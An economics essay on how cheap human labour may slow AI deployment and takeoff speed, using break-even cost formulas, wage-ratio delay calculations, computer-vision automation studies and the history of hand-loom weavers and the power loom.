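# Cheap Human Labour as a Brake on AI Deployment and Takeoff Speed

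## Cheap labour, automation and takeoff speed

Employers often leave a working machine unused because people will do the same job for less. Marx wrote in *Capital Volume One* that English employers in the nineteenth century did not adopt an American machine for breaking stones, because the labourers who did this by hand earned so little that the machine would have raised costs. He added that women were still sometimes used instead of horses to haul canal boats in England, for much the same reason.

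An employer compares a machine's price with the wages it would save, not the hours of labour. A machine can therefore pay for itself in one country and lose money in another where wages are lower, even if it saves the same labour in both. Marx used this to explain why some machines invented in England were used only in North America. He gives no prices for the stone-breaker in that passage, so the gap between the machine's cost and the wages it would save is unknown. Elsewhere in the chapter he does give prices for a steam plough, which did in an hour, for threepence, the work of 66 men who together cost 15 shillings, or 180 pence. No plausible wage cut would close that sixtyfold gap. Law could also end cheap labour. Mine owners employed women and children under ten until an Act forbade it, and Marx says they turned to machinery only then.

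The same cost comparison now applies to artificial intelligence. A company that needs customer questions answered can pay for an AI system or for a call-centre worker in Manila, and it will compare the two prices. If many companies keep choosing the worker, AI could become capable of a large share of the world's work well before it does that work. Anyone forecasting how fast AI will change the economy therefore has to ask how long that could last and how it would end.

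### Who the cheap substitutes are

A *cheap human substitute* is low-paid labour that a firm can use in place of a machine. The main groups are offshore, contract, migrant and displaced workers. These groups overlap. For example, a freelance illustrator in Lahore who draws for a London publisher is both an offshore and a contract worker.

Firms send work offshore to countries where wages are lower. Fortune put the pay of Filipino call-centre workers at about $243 to $1,948 a month, against an average of about $2,866 in the United States. On wages alone, an American worker costs about 1.5 to 12 times as much. An AI system that is cheaper than the American may therefore still be much more expensive than the Filipino.

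Contract workers take their pay by the task, the project or the short contract, and the firm does not keep them as employees. Their hourly rate is not always low. What makes them cheap is that the firm pays for no idle hours and can stop buying when it likes. (It can also switch to a machine later without laying anybody off, so a contract workforce may be easy to keep and easy to drop.)

Employers usually turn to migrant workers for jobs that can't be sent abroad, such as picking fruit, cleaning hotels and building houses. These workers compete mostly with robots and farm machinery, and language models affect them less, at least directly.

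Displaced workers, who have lost better jobs to machines and accept lower pay elsewhere, are an unusual group because automation itself creates them. Marx described how machinery throws people out of work in some trades, they crowd into others and push down wages there, and the low wages keep machines out. *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026) gives a modern version. It is a fictional memo from June 2028 by the investment research firm CitriniResearch, which labelled it a scenario and not a prediction. In the memo, a product manager earning $180,000 a year loses her job to AI and ends up driving for Uber for $45,000, and a few hundred thousand people like her push down pay for everyone already doing such work. CitriniResearch described the resulting spiral as having "no natural brake". Marx's reasoning suggests that it has at least a partial one, since each cut in pay makes the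 next machine harder to justify. In the scenario, self-driving vehicles start to replace the drivers anyway, which is also possible if the cost of machines falls faster than wages.

### What AI can do, and where firms use it

*Deployment* is the use of AI in actual work, as distinct from what AI can do. Economic historians have long made this distinction about technology. In *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) conclude from the first industrial revolution that technical capability, commercial scale and labour-market adjustment are distinct stages. In their model, a firm gives a task to AI only when computing, retries and human review together cost no more than the worker.

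*Transformative AI* is AI able to change the economy about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Karnofsky introduced the term in 2016 in *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence*, because he wanted a label broader than "superintelligence" or "artificial general intelligence". He set the bar at a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Economists have since adopted the term, and *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, lists nine large problems that such AI would pose for economics. The definition specifies the AI's effects but leaves its design open. AI that could remake the economy will not do so until firms use it, so deployment matters a great deal.

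*Takeoff speed* is how quickly AI goes from doing a modest share of valuable work to doing nearly all of it. "Doing" can mean either being able to do the work or actually being used for it, and cheap labour matters to the gap between the two. Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, measured them separately. Capabilities takeoff is the time from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them. Impact takeoff concerns what AI actually changes, for instance the time from real use in 20 per cent of economic tasks to real use in more than 95 per cent. Davidson's loose guesses, described as such in the paper, were about three years for the first and about ten for the second, assuming the AI reliably did what people wanted of it. Davidson attributed the longer figure to the usual lag before a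 new technology shows up in growth, resistance from workers and organisations whom AI would replace, and caution about handing over decisions, but did not list cheap labour as a reason.

Wages do affect this measure of capability indirectly, though. In the full report for Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation where Davidson worked, "readily" means that firms would find it profitable to make the changes needed for AI to do the task, and could make them within a year if they treated this as a priority. If the alternative is a worker at $243 a month, some tasks that AI can perform perfectly well don't meet the profitability condition. Two people who agree about what a model can do might therefore still disagree about whether it has reached the 20 per cent mark.

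Cheap human labour could slow the deployment of AI without slowing its improvement. In Davidson's framework, AI gets better as developers spend more *compute* (processing capacity) on training and find better algorithms, and neither requires businesses such as call centres to adopt AI. AI's own labour would speed up progress most in AI research, where human labour is among the most expensive in the world. Davidson expected lighter regulation and fewer delays there, and so expected AI's impact on research to follow its capabilities fairly closely. A developer might even prefer to keep its best systems for research and delay selling them widely.

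Cheap labour could slow progress in AI capabilities by reducing AI companies' revenue. Sales help fund the next round of training and persuade investors to fund the rest, so AI companies would have less to spend if cheap workers kept a large part of the market those companies were counting on. How much less would depend on which markets the workers kept. A developer that earns most of its revenue from software firms in California, for example, would lose little if Philippine call centres continued to use human workers.

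Cheap labour is one of several things that can hold deployment back. Regulation can reserve a task for licensed people, and unreliable output can take so much checking that it saves nothing. Firms can also need years to reorganise around a new tool; factories took more than forty years to do so with electricity. A rough test of whether cheap labour is the obstacle is to ask whether the firm would bring in the machine if the worker's pay doubled.

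### Years, months, or a sudden end

*The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil 2026), a survey of opinion for the Carnegie Endowment, sorts the wider argument about AI and work into three camps. The alarmed, such as Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, expect AI to take over a large part of white-collar work within roughly a decade, and think employers will adopt it without much trouble. The patient, such as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, expect the same process to take decades, because AI systems are brittle and make things up and organisations change slowly. The excited, such as the investor Marc Andreessen and, more conditionally, the economist David Autor, expect AI to create more work than it destroys.

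People alarmed about AI and people who expect slower change disagree about barriers to adoption, and cheap labour doesn't fit neatly into either side's case. When those who expect rapid adoption mention pay, they cite it as a reason to automate. Top lawyers often bill more than $1,000 an hour, so the incentive to use AI in their place is immense. The incentive to replace a call-centre worker earning a few hundred dollars a month is much smaller, so adoption could be slow there even if it is rapid in law.

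On cheap labour in particular there are three positions to test:

- Cheap workers will slow the deployment of AI for years.
- They will buy only months, because the cost of AI falls so fast.
- They will hold AI off for a while and then give way abruptly.

The research and advisory company Gartner (2026) gives the plainest version of the first. It predicted in January that by 2030 generative AI would cost more than $3 for each customer query it resolved, above the cost of many offshore human agents. It expects this because data centres are getting more expensive, AI vendors will stop using subsidised prices to grow, and firms will give AI harder queries, which need more computing and expensive staff to support them. The announcement gives no calculation for the $3 figure, and the prediction goes against the usual expectation that computing gets cheaper, so it is best treated as a claim that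 still needs checking.

Citadel Securities' *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), the trading firm's reply to CitriniResearch's scenario, argues that replacing white-collar workers would take vastly more compute than firms use today. That demand would raise the price of compute, and firms would stop replacing workers wherever compute cost more than the person. The note calls this "a natural economic boundary" and says more generally, "Recursive capability does not imply recursive adoption." The argument is about human labour in general, but this limit would restrict automation most where labour is cheapest, since a firm with limited compute would sooner use it to replace a lawyer than a data-entry clerk.

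By June there was some evidence that high prices were limiting AI use. Flight (2026), in *Tokenomics*, also for Citadel Securities, reported that Microsoft had cancelled subscriptions to the coding tool Claude Code and that several companies had received unexpectedly large AI bills. But Flight thought that a recent fall in an index of spending on language models might reflect users moving to cheaper models. If so, this would count against the first position, because customers who found the best AI too expensive had switched to cheaper AI, and Flight does not report them returning to human labour. Flight also expected better hardware and more efficient models to ease some of the constraints over the medium term.

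CitriniResearch's scenario is again the closest to a worked example of the second position, that cheap labour delays automation by only months. India's IT services industry exports more than $200 billion a year because its developers cost a fraction of what American developers do. In the scenario, the marginal cost of an AI coding agent falls to roughly the cost of electricity, and the big Indian firms lose contracts at a growing rate through 2027. The scenario dates the leap in coding tools to late 2025, so even here the delay lasts more than a year. People more often hold a looser version of this position, which doesn't insist on a delay of only months.

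Its best support comes from *Horses*, a short talk in which Jones, one of the first researchers hired at Anthropic, said that the company's model Claude cost a thousand times less than Jones did, and less per word than the cheapest human labour on earth. That was in the summer of 2025. But firms buy finished results rather than words, and Gartner's $3 is the price of a resolved query, including computing and support staff. So Jones and Gartner could both be right. Settling whether AI is cheaper than human labour would require the *cost per accepted task*, meaning everything spent to get one usable result, including failed attempts, checking and correction.

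Jones's talk was mainly about timing, and on that subject it comes close to the third position. Steam engines improved by about 20 per cent a decade for two centuries. For the first 120 years this had no noticeable effect on horses, but between 1930 and 1950 about 90 per cent of the horses in the United States disappeared. Jones had seen something similar at work. Six months after Claude began answering some of the technical questions that new staff used to ask Jones and a few colleagues, 80 per cent of those questions had stopped reaching them. The case is striking, but conditions were very favourable to automation because the employer had built the model and the people it relieved were expensive.

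Roots of Progress' *Big tech transitions are slow* draws the opposite lesson from horses, noting that farmers were still ploughing with them two hundred years after Newcomen's steam engine of 1712. The two accounts are compatible, and together they form the third position, that replacement takes a long time to begin but then happens quickly. The comparison with human workers is limited, however, because a horse needs its feed whatever an engine costs, whereas people can accept lower wages as machines get cheaper, up to a point. Marx saw this difference when he contrasted the known cost of a horse with that of the women on the towpath, whose keep was "below all calculation". Falling wages could therefore make the final stage of replacement slower for people than it was for horses.

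An abrupt end could also come about in other ways. Davidson thought that AI developers might hold back from wide deployment while they improved their systems, and then release far more capable ones all at once. Tawil allows that the patient camp could be right at first, until a research breakthrough removes the obstacles and the predictions of one of the other camps suddenly come true. Neither scenario requires the price of AI to fall below a wage. If price alone drives adoption, the change may well be gradual. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models firms that use no AI until the AI sector reaches a certain level of productivity, use more as productivity rises further, and replace all the labour that AI can substitute for only at a second, higher level. How sudden the change seems to workers depends on how far apart the two levels are and how fast the AI sector gets from one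 to the other.

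## The cost at which a machine replaces a worker

A firm that wants a task done as cheaply as possible will use a machine once the machine's cost per accepted task falls below what a person would cost for the same result. The two costs are equal at the *break-even point*.

Suppose a task takes a worker one hour and costs $30, and one attempt by an AI system uses $8 of computing. If two attempts in five are good enough, the firm pays for an average of two and a half attempts per success, or $20. Someone must also spend 12 minutes checking and correcting, which costs $6 at the same wage. The AI's result costs $26, so the firm saves $4. If only one attempt in three were good enough, the AI's result would cost $30 and the firm would save nothing.

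Esposito and Zhang turn this comparison into a formula. In their model every task takes a person one hour, and five quantities decide whether AI does it instead:

- w, the hourly wage
- p, the price of one unit of compute
- k, the units of compute the task needs, including retries
- γ (gamma), the efficiency of the AI; doubling γ halves the compute that a task uses
- v, the *checking share*, meaning the human time spent reviewing and correcting the AI's result as a fraction of the time a person would need for the whole task

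AI costs pk/γ for computing plus wv for checking, and a firm uses it if the total is no more than w. Rearranging gives the largest compute requirement at which AI is still worth using:

k* = γ(1 − v)w / p

In the example, if compute costs $2 a unit and γ is 1, the cutoff k* is 12 units. The first version of the task needed 10 units, so AI was cheaper. The version with more failures needed 12, right at the cutoff.

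The cutoff moves in proportion to the wage. If the worker (and the checker) cost $6 an hour instead of $30, the cutoff drops from 12 units to 2.4, and AI is used only for tasks that need very little compute. The number of such tasks depends on how compute requirements vary across tasks. Esposito and Zhang assume that the requirements are spread evenly from zero to a fixed maximum and that AI starts out doing a fifth of all tasks. On those assumptions, cutting the wage to a fifth would cut AI's share from 20 per cent to 4 per cent, as long as the price of compute stayed the same.

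In the full model, the price of compute rises as firms use more of it, much as Citadel Securities argued. Adoption in one industry therefore lowers the cutoff in all the others.

Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* argues that almost any level of performance is available at some price, because developers can predict how much more data and computing a better system would take. On this view, a task beyond today's AI has a very large k, and making AI more capable amounts to making it cheaper. That is probably too strong for some tasks, but it lets one formula cover both gains in capability and reductions in cost.

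### Fixed costs and the size of the workforce

The formula leaves out the cost of connecting the AI to the firm's records, adapting it to the work and keeping it running. Esposito and Zhang assume that this is already in place for established work, and note that otherwise the savings, discounted to today's value, would have to cover the investment as well.

In the example, the firm saved $4 a task. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, a dollar saved in each of five years is worth about $4.55 today, if the first year's dollar is not discounted. An integration project costing $1 million therefore pays for itself only if the firm does at least about 55,000 of these tasks a year. A firm that does 10,000 a year should keep its workers, even though the AI is cheaper per task.

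*Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the engineering for a custom computer vision system (software that interprets images) costs $1,765,000 up front and $242,840 a year for maintenance. Over five years that comes to about $2.9 million in today's money, so the system has to replace roughly $630,000 of labour a year to cover its engineering costs, which exclude data and computing. That is the full working time of about 13 workers who each cost $50,000 a year, or about 63 who each cost $10,000. Cheap labour therefore raises the size a firm must reach before automation saves it money, in proportion to the wage gap.

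This protects cheap workers in small firms much more than in large ones. An outsourcing company with several thousand people doing the same job easily meets either threshold. Much of the $2.9 million is engineers' pay, and a firm that can hire cheap clerks abroad can often hire cheaper engineers there too.

Fixed costs also affect timing. If a $1 million system will cost $500,000 next year, a firm that would save $300,000 over the coming year by installing it now does better to wait, even if the system would pay for itself at today's price. Once the firm has installed the system, it can't recover the purchase price, so it compares wages only with the running cost. It may therefore keep using the system even at wages that would have been too low to justify buying it.

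### Why the same machine pays in one country and loses money in another

*Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* (Zeira, 1998) is a modern counterpart to Marx's explanation of why only Americans used certain English machines. It models inventions that let firms use less labour but require more capital. Its main result is that only countries with high productivity adopt them.

Aghion, Jones and Jones restate the model in its simplest form, in which an economy's output comes from many tasks, and each task takes one unit of labour or, once automated, one unit of capital. If a machine that replaces one worker rents for $5 an hour everywhere in the world, a producer who pays that worker $20 an hour saves $15 an hour by using the machine, while a producer who pays $2 would lose $3. Both producers know about the machine, but because of the difference in wages, it makes sense only for the first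 to use it.

Wages are high in the first country because its workers produce a lot. Adopting the machine makes them produce even more, which raises wages further and makes the next machine worth buying. Producers in the poorer country skip the first machine, so wages there don't get this increase. Zeira therefore also finds that adoption considerably widens the productivity differences that caused it.

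The model is about who uses a machine once it exists. Whether cheap labour also discourages invention is less clear. Acemoglu (2009), in *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?*, notes that a larger supply of labour speeds up technological progress in standard growth models, while according to a well-known hypothesis in economic history, scarce labour speeds it up. The question may not matter much for AI, because developers also sell to rich countries and would have reason to build the machine even if nobody in Manila bought it.

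In Zeira's model, producers hire at home, so an American firm faces an American wage. But if a task can be done abroad, the firm can offshore it and pay a poor country's wage, so the poor country's cutoff for automating the task in effect applies to the American firm too.

### How long cheap labour delays break-even

Zeira's comparison is a snapshot, and the price of AI is falling. How much time a lower wage buys is a matter of simple arithmetic and doesn't depend on any study. Call the domestic worker's cost for a task W. A cheap substitute does the same task for W/r, where r is the *wage ratio*. Suppose AI has just become as cheap as the domestic worker, and that its cost halves every h months. After t months it costs W × 2^(−t/h). Setting this equal to W/r gives the delay:

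t = h × log₂(r)

The logarithm is the number of halvings needed to shrink a cost by a factor of r. If the substitute costs one-eighth as much as AI, AI's cost must halve three times to match it. That takes 18 months if AI's cost halves every 6 months, and 36 months if it halves every 12.

| Wage ratio r | AI cost halves every 6 months | Every 12 months | Every 37 months (a fall of 20% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
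| 1.5 | 4 months | 7 months | 22 months |
| 2 | 6 months | 12 months | 37 months |
| 5 | 14 months | 28 months | 86 months |
| 8 | 18 months | 36 months | 111 months |
| 12 | 22 months | 43 months | 133 months |

The first and last rows show the two ends of the range for the pay gap between American and Filipino call-centre workers. Even with the largest gap, the delay is under two years if the cost of AI halves every six months.

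The speed at which AI gets cheaper matters more than the wage gap. Doubling r from 8 to 16 adds only one halving time to the delay, while doubling h doubles the whole delay. People who agree on what Filipino workers earn can therefore disagree by many years about how long those workers will stay competitive. Svanberg and colleagues assumed that computing gets 22 per cent cheaper each year, which is a halving time of nearly three years. At that rate, a worker who is 8 times cheaper stays competitive for more than eight years. But the 22 per cent covers only the price of computing hardware, and AI also gets cheaper as developers find ways to do the same task with less computing.

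The delay starts when AI matches the domestic worker, which may already have happened for some tasks. The calculation also assumes that the substitute's wage stays constant, but it may fall in response to the machine. The ratio r must compare costs per accepted result, as it would for a machine. Someone who earns an eighth as much but takes twice as long costs a quarter as much per result, so r is 4 rather than 8. With h at 12 months, that shortens the delay from 36 months to 24.

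The weakest assumption is probably that the whole cost of AI keeps halving. Suppose an AI result costs $100 today, with $80 going to computing and $20 to the human work around it. If only the computing gets cheaper, three halvings bring the total to $30, not the $12.50 it would reach if the whole cost halved. The total will never fall below $20, however cheap computing becomes. Svanberg and colleagues make the same point about system costs in general: how fast the total falls soon depends mostly on the parts that improve slowly.

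### When checking costs more than the cheap worker

This leads to a case in which the delay never ends. Suppose AI does a task and domestic staff have to check the result, which takes them a fraction v of the time the whole task would take. The checking costs vW. If c is the cost of computing, AI is cheaper than the substitute only if

c + vW < W/r

or, equivalently, c < W(1/r − v). If v is greater than 1/r, the right-hand side is negative. No fall in the price of compute can then make AI cheaper than the substitute, because the checking alone costs more than paying the substitute to do the whole job.

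If r = 5, a task that costs $100 at home costs $20 abroad, and the critical checking share is 20 per cent. If checking takes a quarter of the original time, it costs $25, so AI is more expensive than the foreign worker even if computing is free. AI is still much cheaper than the domestic worker at $100, but a firm that can choose between AI and offshoring will send the work abroad.

Checking also lengthens the delay when v is below the limit. At 15 per cent, checking costs $15 and leaves $5 for computing, compared with $85 when the machine replaces the domestic worker. The cost of computing therefore has to fall by a factor of 17, instead of 5 without checking. In general the factor is (1 − v) / (1/r − v), which grows without bound as v approaches 1/r.

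The result is different if the checker also earns a fifth of the domestic wage. A checking share of 25 per cent then costs $5 and leaves $15 for computing. The condition becomes c < (1 − v)W/r, so if checking takes less time than doing the task, AI costs less than the worker once compute is cheap enough.

| Who checks, with r = 5 | Checking share | Cost of checking | Left for computing | Delay if computing cost halves every 12 months |
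|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | $0 | $20 | 28 months |
| Domestic staff | 15% | $15 | $5 | 49 months |
| Domestic staff | 25% | $25 | Nothing | No end |
| Cheap worker | 25% | $5 | $15 | 28 months |

(The delays run from the point at which AI with a domestic checker became cheaper than the domestic worker.)

Esposito and Zhang use a single wage for workers and checkers, so the exception can't arise in their model. They assumed their checking share of 20 per cent rather than measuring it. If that share were right, and only domestic staff could check the AI's work, AI could not undercut any substitute costing less than a fifth as much as a domestic worker, even if compute were free.

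This exception is probably narrower than the algebra suggests. Someone who can do a task can usually check it, so a firm that trusts a worker in Manila to handle insurance claims would probably trust the same worker to review an AI's handling of them. Domestic staff also check work that comes back from abroad. If they spend 10 per cent of the original time on the offshore worker's results and 25 per cent on the AI's, only the extra 15 points count against the AI. In the r = 5 example, the offshore result then costs $30 in total, which leaves $5 for computing after the $25 spent on checking the AI's work. Much of the cost of checking may also cancel out where the law requires a licensed professional to sign off every result, whether a worker or an AI produced it.

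The checking share also falls as AI becomes more reliable. Cheap computing can help, for instance by letting a firm run a task several times and send a person only the cases in which the answers disagree. The exception therefore applies when compute prices change but reliability does not. It holds best where mistakes are costly and hard to spot, and where firms have learned to trust an offshore team's work without checking it closely.

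### How much computer vision work was worth automating

Most early studies of AI and jobs counted the tasks that AI could in principle affect, which economists call "exposed" tasks. Svanberg and colleagues were among the first to apply the cost rule to each of these tasks. Their estimates use 2022 wages and 2023 computing prices, so they are out of date, but they show which parts of the rule mattered most.

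The researchers started with the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, which lists more than 19,000 tasks, and picked by hand 414 tasks in American businesses that computer vision might do, such as inspecting goods for damage. They asked people familiar with each task how accurate a worker has to be, and used the answers to estimate the cost of building an equally accurate system and running it for five years, including engineering, data and computing. They then compared this cost with what firms of each size paid people to do the task.

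Their example of a task not worth automating is checking ingredients in a small bakery. The task makes up about 6 per cent of a baker's work, so a bakery with five bakers on $48,000 each pays about $14,000 a year for it. A camera and some software could do the checking, but any custom system would cost more than that.

The bakery was typical. Vision tasks accounted for 1.6 per cent of all pay in American businesses outside farming, and firms would have saved money by automating only 23 per cent of that. Computing costs were a small part of the problem. Even with free data, free computing and a small engineering team, the share rose only to 49 per cent, because many of these tasks take only a little of a few people's time in a small firm.

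Firm size was a bigger obstacle than low pay. Svanberg and colleagues tested what would happen if a system were worth twice as much to the firm as the worker it replaced, which has the same effect on the calculation as doubling the worker's pay. The share of work worth automating rose from 23 to 30 per cent. Cheap labour was therefore the obstacle for only about 7 per cent of the work, judging roughly by whether a firm would automate if pay doubled. Most of the rest was not worth automating because firms were too small.

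Sharing systems made far more difference. If a single system could do each task for the whole country, 88 per cent of vision work, measured by pay, would have been worth automating. Svanberg and colleagues doubted that this would happen quickly. A system that finds broken bones in X-rays may not find tumours in ultrasound scans, firms may refuse to share their data, and selling software to thousands of separate companies is slow and expensive.

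"Beyond AI Exposure" also simulates falling costs, starting from 2022. If systems got 50 per cent cheaper every year, machines would be cheaper than people for half of vision work by 2026, but people would still be cheaper for some of it in 2042. If systems got only 10 per cent cheaper each year, machines would be cheaper for less than half even in 2042. Costs have to fall exponentially for the share to rise linearly, for the same reason that the delay formula contains a logarithm. Even in the fastest case, the share of vision work taken over by machines peaks at 6 to 8 per cent a year. By comparison, about 11 per cent of American private-sector jobs disappeared each year between 2017 and 2019, although that figure counts whole jobs and the model counts pay for particular tasks.

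The estimates have some weaknesses. The engineering costs came from a single case study of a forecasting project that did not involve images. About 40 per cent of the tasks needed accuracy above 95 per cent, which was beyond the range of the data behind the cost model. The study also compared machines only with American workers. A firm that could send its images to cheaper workers abroad would have had less reason to automate, so 23 per cent is probably too high for work that can be sent abroad.

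The biggest change since then is that companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic now sell general models and charge per use, which spreads the cost of development over all their customers. This is closer to the 88 per cent case than to the 23 per cent one, although a customer may still have to pay to adapt the model to its own work.

### Automating part of a task

Svanberg and colleagues treated automation as all or nothing. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, models firms as choosing how much of a task to automate. For example, a radiology department could use AI to sort normal scans from abnormal ones and leave the diagnosis to a doctor.

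More accurate AI saves more labour, but each gain in accuracy costs more than the last because adding data and computing helps less and less. A firm should keep paying for accuracy until the next dollar spent would save less than a dollar of labour. If the firm reaches that point before the AI is good enough to work alone, it stops there and people do the rest of the work.

To put numbers on this, Li and colleagues treat a visual task as a process of reducing uncertainty. Before anyone looks at the picture there is some amount of uncertainty about the right answer, and the job is done when it has fallen to the level that a competent worker reaches. The share of human time that AI saves is the share of this reduction that it achieves:

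share saved = (uncertainty at the start − uncertainty after AI) / (uncertainty at the start − uncertainty allowed at the end)

If a task starts at 4, is good enough at 0.5 and the AI gets it to 1.2, the AI has saved 80 per cent of the labour. Psychology experiments support the idea that people take longer to decide when they have more uncertainty to resolve. But in the formula, people pick up exactly where the AI stopped. It includes no time for catching the AI's highly confident wrong answers, so it may understate the checking share.

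Li and colleagues then trained an image model under 80 combinations of data, model size and task difficulty to see how quickly the returns diminish. On a simple task with two possible answers, a small model saved 80 per cent of the labour. A version with 20 times as many parameters, 4 times the data and 5 times the training saved 91 per cent. On a task with 500 possible answers, the same upgrade raised the saving from 35 to 75 per cent.

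Li and colleagues applied the results to American firms, again using computer vision. When each firm had to build its own systems, it was worth automating 10.8 per cent of the work, measured by pay. Partial automation accounted for 8.4 points of this and full automation for only 2.4. The figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 23 per cent, because it counts only the visual part of each task and measures difficulty differently. They conclude that firms will often stop at partial automation rather than go on to full automation.

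The paper's own figures support that claim only if firms keep building their own systems. When one system serves the whole economy, the share of work worth automating rises to 99.6 per cent, of which full automation makes up 95.8 points. Even when systems are shared only within an industry group, the total reaches 96.7 per cent. In the model, then, people keep the work mostly because systems are used at small scale. The difficulty of the task also matters. With systems shared across an industry group, AI takes over nearly all the visual work of airport security screeners, who look for a handful of things, but people keep more than a quarter of the visual work of zoologists, who choose among about 260 possibilities when identifying animals.

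Li and colleagues take wages as given and don't consider cheap substitutes, but a simple example shows the effect cheaper workers would have. Suppose a firm spends $1 million on a task. A basic AI system costs $20,000 and does 60 per cent of the work. Improving it to 90 per cent costs another $100,000, and the last 10 per cent costs $300,000 more. The firm buys the first two stages, which save $600,000 and $300,000, and leaves the rest to people. If its workers were 5 times cheaper, those stages would save only $120,000 and $60,000, so the firm would buy just the first, and people would keep 40 per cent of the work instead of 10 per cent. But if a hundred such firms split the cost of the system, each would pay $3,000 for the last stage, and even the firm with cheap workers would buy it.

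## How falling wages kept hand-loom weavers at work

Workers who compete with a machine may accept lower pay, and a large enough cut makes the machine unprofitable again. In the one-hour task for which AI needs $20 of computing and 12 minutes of human checking, AI undercuts a worker on $30 an hour. If pay falls below $25, the worker is cheaper, even though the checker's pay has fallen too. Firms will then leave the AI unused until computing gets cheaper, and another pay cut would make them wait again.

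Wages can fall without anyone agreeing to a cut, because employers can fill places for less when a trade has more workers than work. Machines often create this surplus by displacing workers from neighbouring trades, as Marx described. The classic case is British cotton weaving, where a quarter of a million people kept working by hand for decades after a machine could do much of their work.

### The collapse in weavers' pay

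To make cotton cloth, spinners turn raw cotton into yarn and weavers turn the yarn into cloth. Machines took over spinning first. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, report that spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of labour in the early eighteenth century and about 300 by 1795. The plentiful, cheap yarn raised demand for weavers, who still worked on hand-looms, mostly at home, and for a while they did very well. Chapman (1904), in *The Lancashire Cotton Industry*, quotes a description of muslin weavers in about 1793 who wore top boots and ruffled shirts to deliver their cloth, and sometimes took a coach.

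Weaving was easy to learn and needed little equipment, so large numbers of people took it up, including many former spinners. A hand-loom weaver's weekly pay then fell from 240 pence (£1) in 1806 to 99 pence in 1820 and 75 pence in 1830, according to figures that the statistician G. H. Wood compiled in 1910 and that Acemoglu and Johnson use.

The price of a piece of weaving fell even further, and this is what an employer would compare with the cost of a machine. At Bolton, the rate for one kind of cloth fell 81 per cent, from 29 shillings in 1797 to 5 shillings and sixpence in 1834. Merchants paid weavers by the piece, and weavers made up for lower rates by working longer. In the good years a weaver might work four days a week; by the 1830s, people reported weavers working six days a week, 14 to 16 hours a day.

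Power looms, which steam engines usually drove, spread slowly at first. Britain had 2,400 of them in 1813, 14,150 in 1820, 55,500 in 1829 and about 100,000 in 1833. Wood's figures for employment show how long the hand-loom weavers held on:

| Year | Hand-loom weavers | Cotton factory workers (spinning and weaving) |
|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 184,000 | 90,000 |
| 1813 | 212,000 | 107,000 |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 126,000 |
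| 1831 | 240,000 | 187,000 |
| 1833 | 213,000 | 208,000 |
| 1839 | 135,000 | 259,000 |
| 1847 | 53,000 | 277,000 |
| 1850 | 40,000 | 331,000 |
| 1862 | 3,000 | 452,000 |

The number of hand-loom weavers was the same in 1831 as in 1820, although the number of power looms had roughly quadrupled by 1829. The number of hand-loom weavers then fell by 44 per cent between 1831 and 1839, and by 61 per cent between 1839 and 1847.

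The steep decline in hand-loom weavers is undisputed, but it may have started a few years later than Wood's figures show. Another contemporary estimate put their number at 250,000 in 1834. W. E. Hickson, an official investigator quoted in Cunningham's *The Industrial Revolution*, wrote in 1840 that there were still almost as many cotton hand-looms as ever. However, he relied on what people in the trade told him, and some of the looms may have stood idle.

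### Did low wages delay the loom, or did the loom lower wages?

Hand-loom weavers' pay was very low while the power loom was spreading slowly. Cunningham thought that the low pay slowed the power loom's adoption. The machine was still at an early stage when 10,000 weavers went on strike in 1813, so it couldn't have caused their distress. But hand weaving had become so cheap that manufacturers saw "little prospect of any saving from the use of machines", and few would invest in something so risky and unpopular. Acemoglu and Johnson put more weight on the opposite effect, that power looms replaced weavers and drove down their pay, while too few jobs opened up elsewhere.

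The dates support Cunningham on the early years. In 1813 weaving factories employed about 3,000 people, compared with 212,000 hand-loom weavers. Chapman thinks competition from the power loom was not serious before 1812 at the earliest. He cites an Oldham diary that describes the misery of coarse-cloth weavers in the early 1790s. The first part of the fall in pay must therefore have had other causes, and the arrival of so many new weavers is an obvious one.

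By 1820 the power loom could have had more effect on weavers' pay. Weekly pay had already fallen by 141 pence by then, out of a total fall of 165 pence between 1806 and 1830. If each power loom did the work of about one and a half hand-loom weavers, the 14,150 looms did less than a tenth as much work as the 240,000 weavers. Even so, cheap cloth from a few factories can lower the price that everyone else gets.

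We can't tell from the dates whether low pay delayed the power loom, because the loom was improving the whole time. The number of power looms grew sevenfold between 1820 and 1833, when pay was at its lowest, but the looms of 1833 were also much faster than those of 1813. The growth therefore doesn't necessarily count against Cunningham. To settle the question, we need to know how good a loom had to be at different wages before it was profitable.

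*The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (Allen, 2016) measures looms in picks per minute, a pick being one pass of the shuttle across the cloth. Allowing for stoppages, a good hand weaver averaged 65. The first commercially successful power loom, which William Horrocks patented in 1803, ran at only 35. It could still compete because a factory could run it for 12 to 14 hours a day and hire women to tend it for less than hand weavers earned. Another new machine coated the yarn with flour paste before it went on the loom, so one woman with an assistant could tend two looms.

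Allen modelled a mill with 100 looms and calculated its profits at the average prices of 1800 to 1814. The mill would have cost about £4,500 to build. To earn the 10 to 15 per cent a year that investors expected, the looms had to run at 36 to 38 picks a minute, very close to the speed Horrocks's loom could reach.

He then supposed that hand weavers had earned no more than building labourers, as they had around 1770. A piece of cloth would have sold for 249 pence instead of 279. Since the yarn cost 189 pence, the amount left for everything else would have fallen by a third, from 90 pence to 60. A power loom would have had to run at about 64 picks a minute to be worth installing, and by Allen's account looms did not reach that speed until 1822. Lower wages for weavers would thus have delayed the power loom by about 19 years.

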